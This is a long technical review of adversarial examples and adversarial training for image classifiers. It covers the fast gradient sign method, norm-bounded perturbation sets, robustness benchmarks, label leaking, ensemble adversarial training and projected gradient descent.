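# The fast gradient sign method and other perturbations in adversarial training: how the choice of attack shapes robustness

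## Background: adversarial examples, perturbation sets and training against an attack

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the trainer uses an attack to alter the inputs in whatever way most raises the model's error, then fits the model to the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alterations can be too faint for a person to see. The choice of attack largely determines what the finished model resists and how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images.

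### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers making up a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its prediction. In modern work the function is a neural network, and its output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Four public image collections supply most of the experiments:

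- MNIST holds handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey, so 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers.
- CIFAR-100 holds photographs of the same size in a hundred classes.
- ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. Networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

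Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Ordinary image files record 256 brightness levels, so the smallest step is 1/255.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one labeled image. It is near zero when the network puts almost all its confidence on the right label, and it grows as that confidence shrinks. Ordinary training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

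The same calculation also works on the image. With the weights held fixed, it gives the input gradient, which has one number for each pixel value, showing how the loss would change if that value moved slightly. This takes little computation because the chain rule gives the input gradient in the same way as the gradient for the weights. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* describes it as finding how much each pixel contributes to the loss. Someone who wants the network to fail can then shift the pixel values in the direction that increases the loss.

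Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that small changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to find an approximate solution. This worked for every network they studied and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set, AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

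Small adversarial changes can harm a classifier far more than heavy random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain that random noise has no preferred direction, so its effects on the network's output mostly cancel, whereas an attack chooses the change at every pixel so that the effects add. In their best-known example, reproduced in the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after each pixel value is moved by about one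 brightness step.

### How far an attack may move an image

Replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would also change the answer, and nobody would call that an attack. The definition therefore needs a limit on the change, and the collection of changes within the limit is the perturbation set. Most work sets the limit with a norm, a rule that assigns a length to the change. Write δ for the change, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. Three norms matter here:

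- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, max |δᵢ|. Limiting it allows a little on every pixel.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). Limiting it caps the total energy of the change, however the attacker spreads it.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, Σ |δᵢ|. Limiting it allows a lot on a few pixels.

The ball of radius ε in a norm is the set of all changes whose length in that norm is at most ε. In ℓ∞ this ball is a cube.

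An ℓ1 limit allows a small change spread over the whole image, but such a change achieves very little. With an ℓ1 radius of 10 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can either change ten pixel values from 0 to 1 or change all 3,072 by less than one brightness step each. If some pixel values affect the loss much more than others, the first option is far better. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing one pixel value doesn't limit how much the others can change, so the attacker may as well use the full ε everywhere.

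The radii of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls are not directly comparable. Two common choices for CIFAR-10 are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ∞ ball allows perturbations of greater ℓ2 length, although its radius is the smaller number. A change of 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates has ℓ2 length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the ℓ2 radius. A point picked at random inside the ℓ∞ ball typically has ℓ2 length about 1.0, twice the ℓ2 radius. An attacker limited to the ℓ2 ball who changes every coordinate equally can move each by only 2.3/255.

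Still, the cube does not contain the ℓ2 ball, because the same ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single coordinate, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Each set therefore contains changes that the other excludes, and a model could in principle withstand every change in one set and still fail on some in the other.

Radii also cannot be compared directly across datasets. The usual ImageNet radius is 4/255 in ℓ∞, half the CIFAR-10 radius, but changing all of an image's roughly 150,000 coordinates by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.

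*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states the usual principle for choosing ε, which is that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the perturbation set. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. MNIST allows much larger radii, often 0.3, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

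There is also a limit to the perturbation radius at which a classifier can be robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, so its attack had evidently failed to find this perturbation.

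Norms are a convenient way to define perturbation sets, but many harmless-looking changes have a large norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel value, often by a lot, but leaves the subject recognisable. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) list small rotations and shifts among the alternatives to norm balls, along with changes that barely alter a second network's internal features.

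### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over natural images. Nothing in that objective refers to an attacker, and the lecture notes argue that adversarial examples should therefore surprise nobody. Adversarial training changes the objective. With θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, L for the loss and S for the perturbation set, Mądry and colleagues write it as

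min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum takes one image and the current weights and asks for the allowed change that does the most damage, which is exactly what an attacker wants to know. The outer minimum then asks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. The form comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that goes back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

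The objective is attractive because it covers every attack confined to S, including attacks not yet invented. If the largest loss in S is small enough for a given image, no allowed change can fool the network on that image.

At each step of training, the program draws a batch of images, searches for the worst change to each under the current weights, and updates the weights using the loss on the changed images. The worst change depends on the weights, but the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this under suitable conditions, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss with the worst change held fixed. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, since their functions have kinks and the search only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training, which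 is evidence that it works but not a proof.

### What a training attack fixes

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, note that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear units, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. An attack approximates the maximum by returning a change inside S, where the loss may be lower than the true maximum but never higher.

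Choosing a training attack means choosing both a perturbation set and how thoroughly to search it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step based on the input gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones. Both can search the same ℓ∞ cube, differing only in how close they come to the point with the highest loss. PGD can also search an ℓ2 ball instead, which changes the set while keeping the number of steps the same.

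If the perturbation set is too narrow, the model isn't trained on perturbations outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and saw its accuracy drop sharply once the test attack went slightly beyond that radius. The trainer can predict this kind of failure, knowing which set the attack covered. Failures caused by too weak a search are harder to notice, because they lie inside the set the model is supposed to handle and appear only when someone tests with a better attack.

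Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it does not depend on a search for the worst perturbation. If an image passes the resulting check, no perturbation in the set can make the model misclassify it. De Palma and colleagues report that on popular image benchmarks the best certified robustness is often far below the best robustness measured with attacks. Researchers still usually measure robustness with attacks.

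### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Robust accuracy is as hard to compute as the inner maximum, so researchers instead report the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a named attack at a stated ε. Croce and colleagues stress that this figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

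A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and attacked it within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a model from the same paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks used as the standard test.

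Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, a leaderboard entry, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the highest figure for CIFAR-10 at this radius. An attack adapted to its design lowered the score to 73.10%, which put it in second place.

The leaderboard also shows the effect of training against an attack. In April 2026 its reference model with ordinary training had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, had 93.68% and 73.71%. That entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, calls progress slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations. A gain of thirty points in robust accuracy in about six years is real progress, but the best model still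 misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker can shift each value by up to eight brightness steps, and these are tiny pictures with only ten possible labels.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the figures for 186 robust models from the leaderboard and set them beside the best clean accuracy that anyone had reported for an ordinary model:

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
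|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

The last column overstates the loss of clean accuracy due to robustness, because the record-holding ordinary models often have stronger architectures than the robust ones. In the two CIFAR-10 rows, models trained for ℓ2 do better on both measures, but this does not show that ℓ2 is the better norm to train in. Bunzel attributes their smaller loss of clean accuracy to the weaker threat, and the comparison of 0.5 with 1.74 supports this explanation.

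## 2014 to 2016: the fast gradient sign method as a training perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues had tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, but the numerical optimiser they used to generate the examples was too slow for extensive experiments. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found a way to make an adversarial example from a single input gradient. They derived the method from a still-disputed theory of why adversarial examples exist.

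### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that neural networks are too nonlinear. They suggested that adversarial examples are improbable but lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear.

The simplest linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every pixel by ε, with the same sign as its weight. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so if the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows with n even though ε stays the same, so with enough pixels, changes too small to see can change the score a lot.

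Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and if the weights are similar in size, the changes typically add up to about εm√n. The attacker's total is therefore larger by a factor of about √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and nearly 400 for an ImageNet one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular neural network designs are almost linear. The common ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Designers like such units because they make networks easy to train. Sigmoid units flatten out at large inputs, but practitioners try to keep them in the nearly straight middle part of their curve. An attack that is ideal for a linear model should therefore damage a network too.

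### The best single step in each norm

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at the image x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

so the attacker wants the δ in the perturbation set that makes Σ gᵢδᵢ largest. In the ℓ∞ ball each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). The whole change is therefore

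δ = ε sign(g)

and the predicted gain in loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. This is FGSM. It maximises the linearised loss exactly, so any error comes from treating the loss as linear.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM also maximises the true loss, because that loss always rises as the score moves away from the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

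*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) and *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derived the corresponding steps for other norms. In the ℓ2 ball, g·δ equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the best change is δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient and makes g·δ equal to ε‖g‖₂. In the ℓ1 ball, the absolute changes to all the pixels can sum to at most ε. Each unit of change to pixel i can add |gᵢ| to g·δ, so the attacker changes only the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, which makes g·δ equal to ε max|gᵢ|.

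Take a gradient with four entries, g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), and ε = 0.1:

| Norm | Best single step δ | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 |
| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016, 0.003) | 0.1 × 3.20 = 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 |

The ℓ∞ step has the largest gain here because, at equal ε, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest a fairer comparison that keeps the typical change per pixel the same. With d inputs, the ℓ2 radius becomes ε√d and the ℓ1 radius εd. In the four-entry example, these radii are 0.2 and 0.4, and the gains become 0.64 and 1.20. The order reverses because most of this gradient lies in one coordinate. FGSM moves the last coordinate as far as the first, although moving the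 last adds only 0.01 to the gain.

Huang and colleagues measured the same effect on real networks. They compared the two steps on MNIST at the same ℓ2 length, 1.5. An ordinary LeNet, an early convolutional network, kept 80.8% accuracy against the sign step but only 51.9% against the step along the gradient.

### How well FGSM worked as an attack

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a shallow softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, misclassify 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read digits altered this much. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. This ε is not comparable with the usual 8/255 because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the images.

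They also tried models that might resist the attack. Averaging twelve maxout networks barely helped, and the group still got 91.1% of images wrong when the attack targeted all twelve. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units are active only near particular points in the space of images, got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. This fits the theory, since an RBF network is far from linear. However, it is also a poor classifier, and attempts to build deeper networks with the same resistance led to high training error.

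The linear explanation also accounts for the earlier, puzzling finding that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and an RBF network. Among the examples that each model also got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%.

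### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

They set α to 0.5 and tried no other value. Lyu and colleagues estimate that computing the perturbations in a simple way roughly doubles the training time.

Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Over five runs, the error on the ordinary test images averaged 0.782%. The larger network scored 1.14% without adversarial training, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

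Adversarial error fell far more, from 89.4% to 17.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the examples it misclassified. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, so the improvement also held against perturbations computed on another model. But all of these tests used FGSM, the same attack used in training, and multi-step attacks later broke networks trained this way.

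For logistic regression it is possible to write down exactly what this training does. Let s be the score in favour of the correct label. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball lowers s by ε‖w‖₁, so training on attacked images alone minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. But here the penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once s is large, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however confident the model is. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used, left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients did no harm but brought no benefit.

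Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks. If ε is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the equal mixture of clean and FGSM loss is approximately

L(x) + (ε/2) ‖g‖₁

so FGSM training penalises the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Training with the ℓ2 step penalises its ℓ2 norm instead. On this account, the choice of attack is a choice of which measure of the network's sensitivity to reduce.

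Lyu and colleagues considered the ℓ2 penalty more natural because it treats all directions alike, and they reported slightly lower clean error with it. Their maxout network reached 0.78%, against 0.84% for the first FGSM result, but the enlarged FGSM network had already reached 0.78%. With convolutional networks, the error was 0.39% against 0.41%, a difference of two images.

Huang and colleagues found that ℓ2 training had a clearer advantage in robustness. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5 along the gradient, their ℓ2-trained network kept 76.0% accuracy, against 74.5% for the FGSM method. On MNIST at length 1.5, the figures for LeNet were 96.3% and 90.7%. These tests favour the ℓ2 method because they use the same attack as its training. Huang and colleagues also trained only on perturbed images, without the clean half of the FGSM method's mixture, so the norm may not explain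 the whole difference.

### Noise, rotations and hidden layers

Random noise takes less computation than FGSM because it needs no gradient. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε, and another on images with each pixel's change drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. The first network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples and the second 90.4%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%, so training on noise gave practically no protection.

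A noisy image is usually about as easy to classify as the original, and sometimes easier, because the effects of noise mostly cancel. FGSM finds one of the rare points in the same cube that are hard for the network to classify. The experiment tested noise as a replacement for the gradient step; researchers later combined the two.

Another concern was that the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the weight update cannot account for how the attack would change as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two perturbations without this drawback. One rotated the vector of pixel values (not the picture itself) by a small angle towards the gradient, and the other added a scaled copy of the gradient to the input. Small rotations reliably fooled ordinary networks, but training on either perturbation reduced error on clean inputs much less than training with FGSM did.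 Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this may be because these examples are easier to resist.

Szegedy and colleagues had reported their best results from perturbing the intermediate values in the network's hidden layers rather than the image. Their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. With unbounded units, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training made the hidden values very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Perturbing the hidden values by rotating them avoids this problem, but it helped less than perturbing the image. Perturbing the last hidden layer worked badly, probably because only a linear layer follows it, and a linear layer cannot learn to resist adversarial perturbations.

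Huang and colleagues also got worse results when they perturbed hidden layers instead of images during training. On MNIST images with gradient perturbations of ℓ2 length 1.5, the network trained with hidden-layer perturbations was 67.3% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the one trained with image perturbations. They noticed that a small change to the image caused a much larger change in the hidden values, so protection against small hidden changes was not enough.

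### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that adding pixels increases the original score w·x as well as the attacker's change to it. If both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling 99% of the test images took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

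They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, a change anyone can see. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. It also matters whether the classifier relies on directions in which real images hardly differ.

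For deep networks, however, good evidence indicates that dimension matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the original estimate, which overlooked that weights start smaller when a unit has more inputs. With weights of order 1/√n, the total εmn grows as √n instead of n. They proved this growth for many standard designs before training, then tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew as √n, and the networks became more vulnerable as the images grew. Strong PGD training largely removed the effect.

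In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, because enlarging small images by copying pixels adds no detail. The larger the images, the smaller the changes that generally sufficed to fool the networks. For an EfficientNet, a modern convolutional network, classifying JPEG-compressed pictures of seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ as image size increased. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space or the design of the networks.

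Another objection to the linear explanation is that networks may not be linear over the distance that FGSM covers. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to locate every join along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Taken literally, the linear explanation would put both images on the same piece.

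Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that this test is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pieces could have almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is a serious problem for the theory, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

They also found that adversarially trained networks have fewer linear pieces, up to five times fewer in some comparisons. This is consistent with linearity causing the weakness, because a linear function can be nearly flat. The weakness depends on the size of the slope, which the penalty on ‖g‖₁ reduces.

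*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves the linear explanation for two-layer networks with random weights. For input vectors of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, and a step of roughly constant length is enough to reverse the output. One gradient step therefore succeeds with high probability, for both ReLU and smooth units. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers, but neither proof covers trained networks.

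The best evidence from trained networks comes from small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, gradient penalties and seven-step PGD. Tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.005, all these methods gave about the same balance between accuracy and vulnerability, and the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. But 0.005 is about one brightness step, a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the linear approximation had to hold over a much shorter distance.

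In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call the linear theory foundational but report that researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. They note that the theory is hard to reconcile with the fact that multi-step attacks beat FGSM. If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and further steps inside the ℓ∞ ball could not improve on the first.

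## 2016 to 2018: why one-step training failed against multi-step attacks

The later steps of a multi-step attack often do far more damage than the first, and networks trained on one-step attacks had almost no protection against multi-step ones. Researchers discovered this in 2016, when they scaled adversarial training to ImageNet, and spent the next two years working out why. The accuracies below date from that period or shortly after, and the best networks now do much better.

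### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images. Networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε, so the researchers drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 brightness steps.

Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM. It takes one signed step that raises the network's confidence in the label it ranks last, whereas FGSM raises the loss for the true label. At ε = 16, an ordinary network classified 29.5% of the attacked images correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 73.9% correctly. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images only from 78.4% to 77.6%.

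Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the step, changing each pixel value by one brightness level at a time and clipping the total change at ε. Twenty such steps reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%. Repeated FGSM steps reduced it to 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%. Training on multi-step examples took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy without making the network more robust. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

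A white-box attacker can use a network's weights to compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and may have to make adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained separately, compared with only 13% for the multi-step version of the least-likely-label attack. The multi-step attacks that defeated one-step training therefore seemed to be of little use to anyone without the network's weights.

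### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with plain FGSM, the attack appeared to help the network. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8. They called this effect label leaking and explained it by the way FGSM uses the true label:

1. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the program running the attack has to supply that label.
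2. The resulting pattern of plus and minus signs depends on the label. The same photograph gets one pattern if its label is "wolf" and another if its label is "husky".
3. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, which makes the pattern regular enough for a network to detect.
4. Training lowers the loss on the altered images, and recognising the pattern is one way to lower it.
5. The test attack uses the true label again. A photograph that the network could not otherwise classify now contains a clue to its label, while the clean version contains none.

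Label leaking disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely-label step, which never uses the true label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. They recommended that anyone testing with a one-step attack replace the true label with the network's own prediction. Label leaking had escaped notice on MNIST because it was rare there. The FGSM-trained classifier from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

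*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack does not use the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of one-step training. If so, a hidden clue cannot fully explain the effect. Another possibility is that the gradient no longer points towards higher loss, so a full step along it makes the image easier to classify.

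### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that one-step training can indeed produce misleading gradients. The training objective contains only the loss at the point where the single step lands. That loss is low if the network is robust everywhere in the cube. But it is also low if the cube contains points with high loss and the gradient at the original image fails to lead there:

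L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that, along some direction, the loss is 5 at distance ε to the right of the image and 0.1 at distance ε to the left. FGSM should step to the right, but a small bump in the loss near the image can reverse the slope there. FGSM then steps to the left, where the loss is 0.1. Training on that point corrects almost nothing, and the point with loss 5 remains.

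Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of sharp curvature in the network from the 2016 ImageNet experiments. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's average gradient was larger (0.17 against 0.10), so the drop was not simply due to a flatter loss surface. Training had weakened the perturbations themselves, not just made the network more resistant to strong ones. Inception v4, which had no adversarial training, misclassified 39.2% of images perturbed using the ordinary network and 31.1% of those perturbed using the trained one.

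They then designed an attack that moves away from the image before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) sign(gradient at x′)

With α = ε/2, the perturbed input stays inside the cube, and the attack needs only one gradient. This attack raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two steps along the network's own gradients raised it to only 58.3%, so the attack was stronger when its first step was random than when it followed the gradient.

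The reassuring result about black-box attackers did not hold up either. One-step perturbations computed on Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on the trained network, ten percentage points higher than perturbations computed on the trained network itself. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with the random first step, but this did not solve the problem. The network was over 90% accurate against the same attack but only 18.0% accurate against twenty steps of PGD.

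Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared how much FGSM and PGD raised the loss during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 weight updates, the two attacks raised it about equally. Signs of a gap appeared after about 8,000 updates, and by 60,000 FGSM raised the loss far less than PGD did. Researchers later named the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting.

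### Perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other networks. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the network being trained or one of several pretrained networks with fixed weights, and computes the perturbations on it. Updates to the network being trained cannot weaken perturbations computed on the fixed networks.

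The table gives their ImageNet error rates at ε = 16/256. The last column gives the error rate for the worst of twenty attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean error | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
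| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training protected much better against transferred attacks than one-step training did, with a small loss of clean accuracy. But error rates were about the same as after one-step training when a white-box attacker took several steps or a random first step. Training Inception v3 also took 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

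The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy under black-box attacks. Such averages can hide serious weaknesses. The eventual winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the perturbations tied to the network in training and searched the cube more thoroughly. In the ℓ∞ ball, PGD works as follows:

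1. Start at a random point in the cube around the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all pixel values in the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where Π stands for the return to the allowed set:

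xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

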